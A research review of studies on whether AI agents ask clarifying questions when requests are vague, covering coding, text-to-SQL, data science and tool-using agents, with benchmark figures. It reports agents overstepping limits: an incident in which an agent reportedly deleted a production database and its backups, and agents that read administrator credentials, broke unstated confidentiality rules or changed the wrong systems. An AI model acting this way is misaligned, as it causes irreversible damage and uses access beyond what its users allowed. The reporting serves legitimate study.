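When given all the missing facts, GPT-5.4 solved 67 percent of the tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 69 percent. GPT-5.5 found twice as many gaps as GPT-5.4, partly because it asked more questions, an estimated 4.5 per task, up from 1.8. But Opus 4.7 was no better than Opus 4.6 at finding gaps. All four models have since had successors, which may behave differently.

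These results come from a research harness. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding tools on the same kind of task. Several of the tools have a built-in way to ask the user, but the agents seldom used it, and some tools discourage or block questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7 percent of the tasks in three attempts, and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 solved 3 percent.

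Trinh and colleagues then added detailed guidance on when and how to ask, along with a second question tool. With the best version for each agent, Codex rose to 53 percent and Claude Code to 15 percent. The most effective change for Codex was a blunt statement that it would fail if it didn't ask, which increased its questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. That statement had little effect on Claude Code, which improved more with a new rule to ask even when the code implied an answer.

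That rule does little harm on *HiL-Bench*, where the code never contains the answer. In an ordinary repository, it would make an agent ask about many things it could have found out itself. None of these tests includes complete tasks, so they don't measure how many needless questions the new guidance would cause.

### A separate agent to look for gaps

Another way to improve asking without training is to have a separate agent look for gaps in the request. An agent that also has to write the code may start coding without checking whether the request is complete. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, split these jobs between agents and tested this setup on vague versions of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, the collection behind *Ambig-SWE*. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness, the setup fixed 69.4 percent of the 500 bugs, compared with 61.2 percent for a standard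 single agent.

The gain is large enough to matter, but some of it may come from several agents doing more work per bug than one. Edwards and Schuster also report that their system asked less on simple tasks and more on complex ones, which they take as a sign of well-calibrated uncertainty. This is only indirect evidence of good judgment, because the need to ask depends on how much information is missing rather than on how hard the task is. For example, a hard bug needs no questions if the report is complete.

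According to Fang and colleagues, *ClarifyCoder* instead fine-tunes a model on synthetic examples so that it recognizes ambiguous programming requests and asks about them rather than guessing. Because the method is both trained on and meant for code generation, its success would show that models can learn to ask in coding, but not that asking learned in other tasks carries over to it.

Training a model to ask clarifying questions is most useful when instructing it to ask doesn't work, as with Qwen 3 Coder, or when an agent must still ask good questions in a kind of task for which nobody has tuned the prompt.

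### From finding a bug to fixing it

The main test of transfer within coding comes from Sun and colleagues, whose method, PPP, penalizes questions that take the user a lot of effort to answer. They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model, to list the functions responsible for a bug in a repository it could read but not change. They then gave the trained agent the full task, in which it had to edit the code and pass the project's tests.

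On the training task itself, the share of vague reports about which the agent asked at least one question rose from 50 to 100 percent. Sun and colleagues report that it continued to ask rarely about precise ones. The results for full repair, on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, were as follows:

| Full repair | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per task, vague reports | 0.10 | 1.8 |
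| Bugs fixed, vague reports | 29% | about 36% |
| Bugs fixed, precise reports | 56% | about 53% |

The trained agent's readiness to ask clearly carried over to coding. It asked almost two questions per task, up from 1.2 when it only had to find the functions, while the untrained agent asked about one question in every ten tasks. How it asked seems to have carried over too, since an even larger share of its questions were easy for the user to answer.

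The effect on repairs is less certain, because a net gain of seven tasks in 100 could be luck. If the outcome changed on 25 of the tasks, for example, a difference of seven or more in either direction would happen by chance almost a quarter of the time. Still, the agent improved on vague reports and not on precise ones, so it probably didn't just become a better programmer. Before training, Seed-OSS-36B's success rate was about 27 points lower on vague reports than on precise ones, and afterwards it was about 17 points lower. This pattern is clearer than the one in Zhao and colleagues' tests on science questions, where the trained model also became much more accurate on questions with nothing missing.

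The two tasks are moderately different. The output, the length of the job and the available actions all changed, but the question tool and the method of making reports vague stayed the same, and finding the faulty functions is a step in repairing them. For full repair, Sun and colleagues discuss how often the agent asked questions when reports were vague, but not when they were precise. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the agent still asked questions than that it still distinguished vague reports from precise ones. The slight fall on precise reports might mean that the agent interrupted its work with needless questions, but it is small enough to be chance.

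The earlier comparison between PPP and training for task success alone is more informative with the untrained model and GPT-5 beside it:

| Finding functions from vague reports | Score for finding the right functions | Sessions that took little effort from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | 39 | 44% |
| Trained on task success only | 57 | 42% |
| Trained with PPP | 56 | 76% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 56 | 37% |

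Training the agent for task success did not reduce the effort it required from the user. GPT-5 found the functions about as well as the trained agents did, but it required the most user effort, which again suggests that skill at coding and skill at asking questions develop separately.

The penalties for burdensome questions seem to have been essential. In preliminary runs without bonuses or penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and Sun and colleagues rated about half of them good. With both in place, it asked 1.10, and 93 percent were good. So the penalties mainly taught the agent to leave out bad questions, though the number of good ones also fell, from 2.39 to 1.02 per session.

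### From databases to software

None of these coding experiments starts with a model that learned to ask clarifying questions in question-answering tasks. CollabLLM tested transfer in the opposite direction, from coding chats to questions about a passage. *HiL-Bench* comes closest to testing transfer into coding from another kind of task, since it trained a model on one technical field and tested it on another.

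They trained one copy of Qwen3 32B on 120 database tasks, in which an agent writes a query to answer a question, and tested it on 30 unseen software tasks. They trained a second copy on software tasks and tested it on database tasks. A database task might refer to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", and a software task might require a fallback value without specifying it. The main score was Ask-F1, the benchmark's combined measure of relevance and completeness.

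Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench* that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points for databases and 17 for software when training and test tasks came from the same field. It also rose, though by less, when models trained in either field were tested in the other. The models also solved more tasks.

The reward strongly encourages asking. A question that addresses a new gap earns 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated one loses 0.1. At the end, the agent also earns a reward equal to the share of gaps it found. In a task with four gaps, finding one is worth 0.55 in total, so a question is worth trying if it has more than about a 15 percent chance of finding a new gap. On new tasks from the same field, training raised both the share of gaps found and the share of questions that were relevant. Asking about everything would have raised the first but lowered the second, so the training must have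 improved the questions and not only their number.

*HiL-Bench* concludes that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than learning habits specific to databases or software. The transfer is encouraging, but the evidence does not establish that conclusion. The two sets of tasks share a harness, a question tool and a style of gap, and every task in both has at least three gaps. A model that had learned to stop several times and ask for exact values, whatever the task, would also have improved in both fields. Neither the training nor the test includes tasks without gaps, which could rule this out.

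## Does it carry over to data analysis?

A coding agent that misreads a request may run into a failing test, but there is rarely such a warning in data analysis. If an agent predicts the wrong column, optimizes the wrong measure of success or counts the wrong customers, its program still runs and produces a plausible number.

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, give a small example from text-to-SQL, the task of turning an ordinary question into a database query. A user asks for the average rental price per day of these films:

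| Film | Price | Rental period | Price per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $6 | 2 days | $3 |
| Second | $6 | 6 days | $1 |

Averaging the two daily prices gives ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average period gives $6 / 4 = $1.50. The first method counts every film equally and the second counts every rental day equally, so the user could want either. When Xu and colleagues asked four models the same question with a real film database, all four used the first method. Two of them mentioned the choice, and only one also gave the other figure.

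Some ambiguities in a request don't affect the answer. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a user who wants total revenue from three completed orders totaling $100 and a pending order with no recorded amount. The total is $100 whether or not pending orders count. If the pending order is later recorded as $50, the total becomes $150 with it and $100 without it, so the system should ask whether to include it. The paper's system runs the competing queries and asks only about choices that change the result. When the system instead asked about every ambiguity in simulated sales tasks, 79 percent of its questions were irrelevant.

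### Unclear targets and unclear metrics

*Ambig-DS*, the source of the bicycle-rental task in the first section, tests whether agents ask clarifying questions before building a predictive model. Stoisser and colleagues made it from public machine-learning competitions. In 51 tasks they hid which column to predict, and in 61 others they hid the metric, the rule for scoring predictions.

To hide the target column, they renamed it, replaced the other columns' names with codes, and added a decoy adjusted to be about as easy to predict as the target. Several statistical methods and language models were tested on picking out the true target, and none did reliably better than chance.

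The ambiguous versions that hide the metric differ from the originals only in their instructions. One task asks which aerial photographs contain a cactus. The original instructions explain that the score depends on the predicted probabilities, while the ambiguous ones mention only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". An agent might then submit yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in a similar task about requests for free pizza, and its score fell from 0.59 to 0.34.

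Here are the average scores, from 0 to 1, when the column was unclear:

| Agent | Complete task | Unclear column | Unclear column, one question allowed | Predicted the wrong column without a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% |
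| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% |

The error rates aren't surprising, because an agent that has to guess between two equally plausible columns will be wrong about half the time. The agents could have told the user they were guessing, but at most 4 percent of any agent's final answers presented the choice of column as an assumption the user could change. Some agents had noticed the ambiguity, and in 64 percent of its runs Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned it while working. On the bicycle task, it decided that the two columns counted different types of rider and predicted their sum, which lowered its score from 0.94 to 0.69.

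When the metric was unclear, scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09, and asking a question recovered nearly all of the loss. The agents rarely mentioned the missing metric in their work. The two sets of tasks come from different competitions with different scoring scales, so their losses aren't comparable.

### Permissive and cautious instructions

When Stoisser and colleagues allowed a question, the agent could inspect the data and then ask one question of up to 50 words before building any models. Another language model answered truthfully, but gave only the information requested. In the permissive version, the agent was told only that it could ask one question or none. In the cautious version, it was told to ask only if the instructions and data left the task unsolvable, and was warned of a penalty for needless questions. The table gives the ask rate and false-ask rate in percent, with discrimination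 in brackets.

| Agent | Column, permissive | Column, cautious | Metric, permissive | Metric, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 (10) | 96 / 2 (94) | 95 / 95 (0) | 16 / 5 (11) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 (2) | 51 / 8 (43) | 79 / 87 (−8) | 0 / 5 (−5) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 (0) | 67 / 2 (65) | 100 / 100 (0) | 5 / 5 (0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 (47) | 94 / 0 (94) | 100 / 33 (67) | 70 / 0 (70) |
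| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 (29) | 33 / 4 (29) | 100 / 87 (13) | 0 / 0 (0) |

With the permissive instruction, most agents asked about nearly everything. Their needless questions were mostly about style or were requests for modeling advice that the answering model wasn't allowed to give. Asking also didn't guarantee a useful answer. When allowed to ask, GPT-5.4 did so on 94 percent of the tasks with an unclear column, but it still predicted the wrong column on 24 percent.

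The cautious instruction mostly raised GPT-5.4's threshold for asking about unclear columns, since its d′ barely changed, from 1.2 with the permissive instruction to 1.3. With the cautious instruction, Gemini 3 Flash almost stopped asking needless questions but still asked about nearly every unclear column, so its d′ rose from 0.9 to 3.8. Gemini could evidently distinguish unclear columns from clear ones under the permissive instruction too, but that wording had hidden this ability.

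When the metric was unclear, the same instruction nearly stopped four of the five agents from asking. They may have assumed that the usual metric for that type of task applied, in which case the cautious instruction gave them a reason not to ask.

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents cannot reliably tell when to ask. That fits most of the results but seems too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the cautious instruction, the model asked about most of the gaps of both kinds and never asked about a complete task. Training would have to work very well to beat that prompt. Yet in the runs where the model had no chance to ask, it never mentioned the missing metric in its working, so even an agent's working can leave out gaps that the agent is able to recognize.

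The tasks are somewhat artificial. Real tables usually have informative column names, and real managers don't always answer promptly or correctly. *Ambig-DS* also covers only two of the choices an analyst makes and leaves out others, such as which customers to include.

### Database queries

Newer text-to-SQL tests cover a wider range of gaps. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions such as "List recent courses", where nothing defines "recent". Each model first classified the question and then talked to a simulated user. The models mistook about half of the ambiguous questions for answerable ones, and asked for clarification in only 15 percent of the conversations about those. When told the correct type of question, they asked in 80 percent.

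The models used the replies to their clarifying questions well. On one of the two datasets, they answered 20 percent of the ambiguous questions correctly when they had to respond at once, 65 percent when they could ask for clarification, and 72 percent when the researchers stated the intended meaning in advance. When they received a relevant reply, their accuracy came within three percentage points of their accuracy with the meaning stated in advance. Most of the remaining gap therefore came from conversations in which they didn't ask.

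Requests with several gaps also require a model to keep asking. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adapted requests from *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), whose annotators had made precise requests vague, for example by replacing "over 80" with "elderly". On requests with an average of 3.6 gaps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 23 percent correctly without asking and 74 percent when it could ask. But it addressed only 2.6 of the gaps on average, so some of its correct answers depended on lucky guesses.

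Telling the agent to ask ten questions raised accuracy to 89 percent, but about half of the questions were unimportant or had no available answer. When Li, Gong and colleagues told the agent to plan its questions first, it planned an average of 4.1 and asked 3.3, often because it became confident enough to stop after a few replies. Requiring it to ask or explicitly drop every planned question before submitting a query raised the share of gaps addressed from 81 to 88 percent. All these figures come from tasks the agent could solve once it had every answer, so accuracy on ordinary requests would probably be lower.

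A database can often compute both answers to an ambiguous query in seconds, so a clarifying question isn't always the best response. Xu and colleagues instructed four models to state their assumptions and give alternative queries. When a model could answer both readings of a request, it did so only 15 to 58 percent of the time. The models almost never raised an ambiguity where the wording was clear, so their main fault was failing to mention real ones.

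Xu and colleagues then built a system that first decides whether a request leaves a choice open and, if so, answers each interpretation separately. In simulated conversations, it needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking for clarification. For the rental prices, showing both figures is probably better than asking, but an agent about to spend two hours building a predictor has a stronger reason to ask first.

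### Training on tables and databases

Chen and colleagues did some of the earliest work on training language models to ask clarifying questions about data. In 2024, they tested their method, ACT, on PACIFIC's financial questions and on AmbigSQL, a set of database requests they made. For AmbigSQL, they used Gemini Ultra to rewrite clear requests as vague ones, so that "Return the number of airports" became "How many are there?"

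A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ACT chose correctly between asking and answering on 81 percent of AmbigSQL requests after 50 training examples, and on 99.9 percent after 250. Half of the requests were ambiguous, so the model asked about 62 points more often on ambiguous requests than on clear ones after 50 examples, and about 100 points more often after 250.

The near-perfect score probably owes more to an easy test than to the method, since simply imitating the example conversations reached 99.8 percent. Gemini had written all the vague requests and none of the clear ones, so a model could succeed by recognizing Gemini's writing. The model was also much better at choosing when to ask than at writing queries. After training on 250 examples, it wrote a correct query only 52 percent of the time, while Gemini Pro 1.5 reached 70 percent with ten examples in its prompt and no additional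 training.

On PACIFIC, the model trained with ACT also made better use of the user's replies. In one example, a user asks for a company's total liabilities without naming a year, and the table lists $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. The model trained by imitation answered $909, while the model trained with ACT asked which year and then correctly answered $1,305. With 50 training examples, answers that followed a clarifying question scored 57 out of 100 with ACT and 44 with imitation.

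None of this is evidence of transfer to data analysis. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset and tested it on new examples from that dataset, and they left open how the method would work across several tasks. Li, Wu and Meng trained a model on PACIFIC and tested it on trivia, so they measured transfer from data analysis rather than to it.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) comes closer by testing near transfer between two text-to-SQL collections, Ambrosia and AmbiQT. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Ambrosia to list every reading of an ambiguous question, then tested it on AmbiQT. The table shows how often each model found all the valid readings on AmbiQT.

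| Model | Training on Ambrosia | Found all readings on AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | None, instructed to list readings | 9.3% |
| 4 billion parameters | Imitation | 9.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 49.1% |
| 235 billion parameters | None, instructed to list readings | 38.2% |

Imitation worked well on Ambrosia itself, but the model apparently learned that dataset's typical database structures and queries. Reinforcement learning generalized better. The model only listed possible interpretations of a request and never had to decide whether to ask the user a question. The result therefore suggests that recognizing alternative interpretations can transfer within text-to-SQL, but it does not show whether asking transfers too.

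### The missing test

*HiL-Bench* comes closest to testing transfer to data analysis. In its experiment, a model trained to ask about software tasks also improved on database tasks. There was plenty of room to improve, since four leading models without this training solved only 5 to 39 percent of the database tasks when they had to ask for missing facts, compared with 86 to 91 percent when given all the facts. Every task was missing information, so the experiment didn't measure how often the trained model asks when nothing is missing.

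No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model trained to ask clarifying questions in ordinary conversation also asks them in data analysis. *Ambig-DS* would suit such a test because each ambiguous task has a complete version. Researchers could use it to compare the original Qwen3.5-27B with the version that Zhang, Bao and colleagues trained on requests to an assistant, giving both the cautious instruction that worked well for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge should check whether each question concerns the hidden column or metric, since agents used many of their free questions to ask about style.

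The 51 pairs with an unclear column would be enough to detect only a large effect. If a model asked on 60 percent of the ambiguous tasks and 10 percent of the complete ones, the 50-point difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Adding requests like the one about revenue, where two readings sometimes give the same total, would also help distinguish a model that has learned when a question is useful from one that has learned to ask whenever wording is vague. Only the second would ask when the totals are the same.

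## Does it carry over to agents that act through tools over many steps?

An agent that works through tools has more ways to get missing information than a chatbot. In the tasks in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent can read and edit files, replay recorded requests, run experiments and ask the user. In one task, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells the agent to "add a retry module to pay again". The payment records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so a plain retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so the agent has to find it in the records instead of asking.

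Users often seem to leave requirements out of their instructions to agents. In 100 real sessions with coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56 percent of first instructions left out a requirement that later proved necessary. An agent could have studied the project to work out about half of the useful requirements that users added later. A habit of asking would therefore help with only some of these gaps.

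An agent may also discover a gap only after it has started work. Huang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to set up access rules for a shared folder. Before creating anything, it listed its tools, read the policy, and then asked which permissions to apply.

Some mistakes are also impossible to undo. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS, where an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups. Under the expected-regret formula from the first section, a 10 percent chance of picking the wrong database means an average loss of six minutes if the mistake takes an hour to repair, but 100 hours if it takes 1,000. An agent should therefore need much less doubt before asking in the second case.

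### What a question is worth in a long task

Pu and colleagues measured the value of questions by removing information from tasks that agents could otherwise do. In their method, LHAW, a language model splits a complete task into pieces of information. It rates each piece for criticality (would the task fail without it?) and guessability (could the agent infer it?), both from 0 to 1:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

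The program then deletes one or two pieces, favoring high-priority ones. The final collection has 285 shortened tasks: 100 that require many outside tools, 85 office tasks from a simulated software company, and 100 code repairs. Agents could reach a simulated user through a tool called `ask_user`. In the table, a task counts as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Tool tasks solved, without → with questions | Points gained per question | Ask rate, tool tasks | Ask rate, office tasks | Ask rate, code repair |
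|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% → 78% | 0.15 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% → 71% | 0.17 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 72% | 0.16 | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% → 65% | 0.15 | 50% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% → 74% | 0.07 | 97% | 87% | 81% |

The gain per question is the rise in the share of tasks solved, divided by the total number of questions across all runs. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions and gained 32 percentage points, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 gained as much but asked more than twice as many questions. The measure is useful only for comparing models on the same set of tasks, because the same behavior on a test twice as large would give half the gain per question.

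An untrained model's ask rate depends strongly on the kind of task. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79 percent of office runs and 11 percent of code repairs. Part of the difference is reasonable, since a repository often contains the missing detail, and agents could complete a larger share of the shortened repairs anyway. But GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of the repairs, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent, so asking could still help. Every task in the collection has something missing, so these figures don't measure how often the models would ask needlessly.

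Gemini 3 Flash's average partial score on code repair was 7 points higher in the runs where it had the question tool, even though it asked no questions. Random variation between runs can evidently produce changes of that size.

When it could ask, Opus 4.5 solved 74 percent of the tool tasks with one piece of information missing and 81 percent with two missing. Three of the other four models also did slightly better with two pieces missing, perhaps because a larger gap is easier to notice. The groups are small, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that models ask more readily about obviously incomplete requests.

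Pu and colleagues also varied what the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. The model asked 124 questions when the prompt described a busy executive, and its partial score rose by 16.7 points. It asked 266 questions when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to help, and its score rose by 25.6 points. The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, and the next 142 added about 0.06 each. Changing a short note in the prompt more than doubled the number of questions, so an agent's readiness to ask is easy to change without training.

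### The same model in different harnesses

The harness also changes how often a model asks. For AM-Bench, the source of the harness figures in the first section, Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One was complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. This table gives the share of underspecified runs in which each combination of model and harness asked for clarification:

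| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |

On the same tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked clarifying questions in 3 percent of runs in the OpenClaw harness and 47 percent in the NullClaw harness. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw than in NullClaw. The effect of a harness therefore depends on the model, and you can't predict one model's response from another's.

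On underspecified tasks, agents in NullClaw asked 17 points more often than agents in the other harnesses, but on complete tasks only about 6 points more often. They were therefore about 11 points better at telling the two apart, so a lower threshold for asking doesn't fully explain their higher rate.

Across all models and harnesses, agents also asked in 32 percent of runs with a missing goal, but in only 5 percent of runs with a missing constraint. An agent can hardly continue without a goal, but it can finish a task without knowing a constraint. In one scheduling task, for example, the missing constraint was a ban on accessing confidential material. Agents completed 77.5 percent of the tasks with missing constraints, about the same as for complete tasks, but broke the unstated rules in 95 percent of runs. It's debatable whether an agent should ask about a rule nobody has mentioned, but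 some agents read an administrator's credentials, which ought to prompt a question even without a rule.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues assigned each run that included a question the same agent's success rate on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, the success rate on tasks with a missing goal would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. On tasks with a missing constraint, it would rise only from 0 to 3.2 percent, because the agents rarely asked.

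### Does greater potential damage prompt more questions?

Ji and colleagues tested this on routine software operations jobs, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 jobs, each with 32 versions of the instruction. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target (a full name, or just "the old one"), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared production system. The system and the correct action stay the same across versions of a job, and a program checks afterwards what the agent changed.

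Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked a question in 42.0 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 47.1 percent when it could spread. With about 1,100 runs in each condition, that rise is probably real, but it is tiny compared with the rise the expected-regret calculation implies.

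The test may understate the effect somewhat, because the vaguer descriptions of the action also suggested a production system, even in the cases meant to be contained. The kitchen experiment in the first section showed that people don't respond very strongly to stakes either.

Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, with the rate rising at each step from a full name to a vague reference. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because the agent can see several candidates and ask which one the user means, whereas danger alone doesn't point to a missing fact. But the agents still guessed far too often. When they acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 68 percent of runs with a precisely named target, but in 9 percent with the vaguest references.

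UnderSpecBench also compares harnesses, and here more asking didn't make the agents safer:

| Model and harness | Asked | Did only the right thing | Changed the wrong thing or too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
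| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its own harness as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues conjecture that this is because its own harness has a built-in way of asking the user. Yet the model did damage equally often in both. The extra questions seem to have come mostly when it would otherwise have done the job correctly or stopped after a harmless trial run, so its own harness apparently didn't make it more likely to ask when it was about to make a mistake.

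### Trained agents in new games

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents in five simulated environments and kept three others for testing. In training, the agents planned trips, uncovered the twist in a story, worked out a numerical rule, argued with a user and handled customer service. The test environments were Intention, Telepathy and Search.

Only Intention calls for clarifying questions in the usual sense, because the user gives a vague instruction and the agent earns credit for uncovering the missing details. In Telepathy, the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of, as in Twenty Questions. In Search, the agent can look things up and answer but can't question the user, so a better score there can't come from asking.

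The held-out games were new but fairly similar to the training ones. Planning a trip also requires finding out a user's preferences, and the story game also requires narrowing down a secret. All the environments share one interface, with separate functions for talking to the user, searching and submitting an answer.

Kong and colleagues tested InfoPO, which rewards replies that change the agent's next action, on the same three held-out environments. *CLEAT*, whose method rewards asking according to how much more it helps than proceeding, reports results for Intention and Telepathy. The papers seem to score Intention on the same scale, except that two divide the scores by 100, so the table shows those two papers' scores multiplied by 100.

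| Training and model | Intention, before → after | Telepathy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| UserRL, Qwen3-4B | 174 → 181 | 49% → 61% |
| InfoPO, Qwen3-4B | 166 → 186 | 49% → 54% |
| InfoPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 125 → 189 | 29% → 49% |
| CLEAT, Qwen3-4B | 185.50 → 209.17 | 49.12% → 57.67% |

Every row shows an improvement, but the UserRL row is the best of four versions, which differ in how they assign rewards. The other three scored between 160 and 174 on Intention, no better than the untrained model. On Telepathy, the four versions won 25, 26, 19 and 20 of 41 games, and the untrained model won 20. The gains were much larger in the training environments. In trip planning, for example, the best version's score rose from 14 to 51 percent. Most of what the 4-billion-parameter model learned from UserRL therefore seems to have helped only in the environments it trained on. There is no untrained 8-billion-parameter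 model to compare with the larger trained ones.

InfoPO's results on Intention are stronger, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, which started far behind the trained Qwen3-4B and finished slightly ahead of it. With the same base models, Kong and colleagues found smaller gains from UserRL on all three held-out environments. But InfoPO's largest gain with Qwen3-4B was in Search, from 44 to 85 percent, and that gain can't come from asking the user better questions. It's also hard to interpret, because Qian and colleagues measured 86 percent for the same model without any training. Because set-ups differ in this way, scores are comparable only within a paper.

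InfoPO's other tests are not evidence of transfer between environments. For collaborative programming and the long customer-service conversations, Kong and colleagues trained on the benchmarks' own training tasks. They also describe results on a box-pushing puzzle and a shopping website as generalization, but those results come from separate training runs with a smaller model.

CLEAT scored highest on both held-out games among the methods compared in its own paper, but simpler methods achieved more than half of its gain on each game without training the agent. Asking when a measure of ambiguity passes a threshold scored 200 on Intention, and prompting the model to alternate between reasoning and acting scored 54 percent on Telepathy. No single untrained method did this well on both games, and the threshold method fell to 20 percent on Telepathy. Imitating example conversations raised the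 score on Intention to 198 but lowered it on Telepathy to 39 percent.

CLEAT's gain on Telepathy was about three and a half more wins in 41 games. The Intention game may also have been less new to CLEAT than it appears, since it takes its instructions from IN3, another collection in *CLEAT*'s experiments. CLEAT also gave its agent a ready-made menu of questions and a controller to pick among them. Without the controller, the trained agent scored 0.4 to 6.1 points lower across six settings, so the agent itself had learned much of the skill, at least in those settings.

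None of these scores account for needless questions. The user in Intention and Telepathy always has something to reveal, and Qian and colleagues set no penalty for extra turns, so an agent that kept asking would do well. Intention is the better measure of asking because Telepathy also rewards clever guessing. The Intention scores suggest that trained agents get more missing details from a user in a new game, but they don't show that the agents can tell when nothing is missing.

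The interface also stayed the same in all three studies. This is a serious limitation because untrained DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 3 to 47 percent of runs, depending on the harness.

### A clarifier trained on retail and tested on airlines

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model, the clarifier, to monitor another agent as it helps a customer. After each tool call, the clarifier either asks the customer a question or stays silent. The researchers did not train the agent itself, so an improvement can't come from the agent learning to use its tools better.

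The clarifier's reward measures how much the exchange helps it predict what the customer really wants:

reward = average over the words of the true goal of [log p(word | conversation, question, reply) − log p(word | conversation)]

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a quieter one. A question that brings up the noise makes the words of that goal more predictable, so it gets a positive reward. A question about the delivery address may get zero reward, or a negative one if the reply is distracting. Not asking always gets zero, so the clarifier has an incentive not to ask when a question is unlikely to reveal much. During training, the simulated customer revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise generic questions would have been rewarded too.

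Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 500 retail conversations and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The airline tasks have their own tools and rules, so they do test transfer to a new domain. But they come from the same benchmark as the retail tasks and share their format, means of asking and type of simulated customer.

Adding a clarifier trained on retail tasks raised five agents' average success on airline tasks by 5.4 percentage points, from 24.5 to 29.9 percent. On retail tasks, the gain was only 1.4 points. All five agents improved on the airline tasks, by between 2 and 12 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, but it gained 10 points with an untrained 8-billion-parameter clarifier, so having any clarifier helped it more than the training did. Three of the other four agents did worse with the untrained clarifier than with none.

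The reward made a large difference to transfer. These results are for one agent, Qwen3-8B:

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Times the clarifier stepped in per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's rating of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

In retail, the training domain, training on the judge's ratings worked as well as training on information gain, but on airline tasks it lowered success to 8 percent. Testing only in retail would have missed this difference between the two rewards. The gap on airline tasks is fewer than five tasks in 50, so its exact size is uncertain.

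Training on information gain also made the clarifier intervene about a third as often as before, while success rose. Untrained clarifiers with 30 billion or more parameters did about as well on the airline tasks but intervened almost four times per task. This is the best evidence from tool-using agents that restraint in asking can transfer. It's indirect, because Deng and colleagues didn't test the clarifier on complete requests and don't report its interventions separately for the airline tasks.

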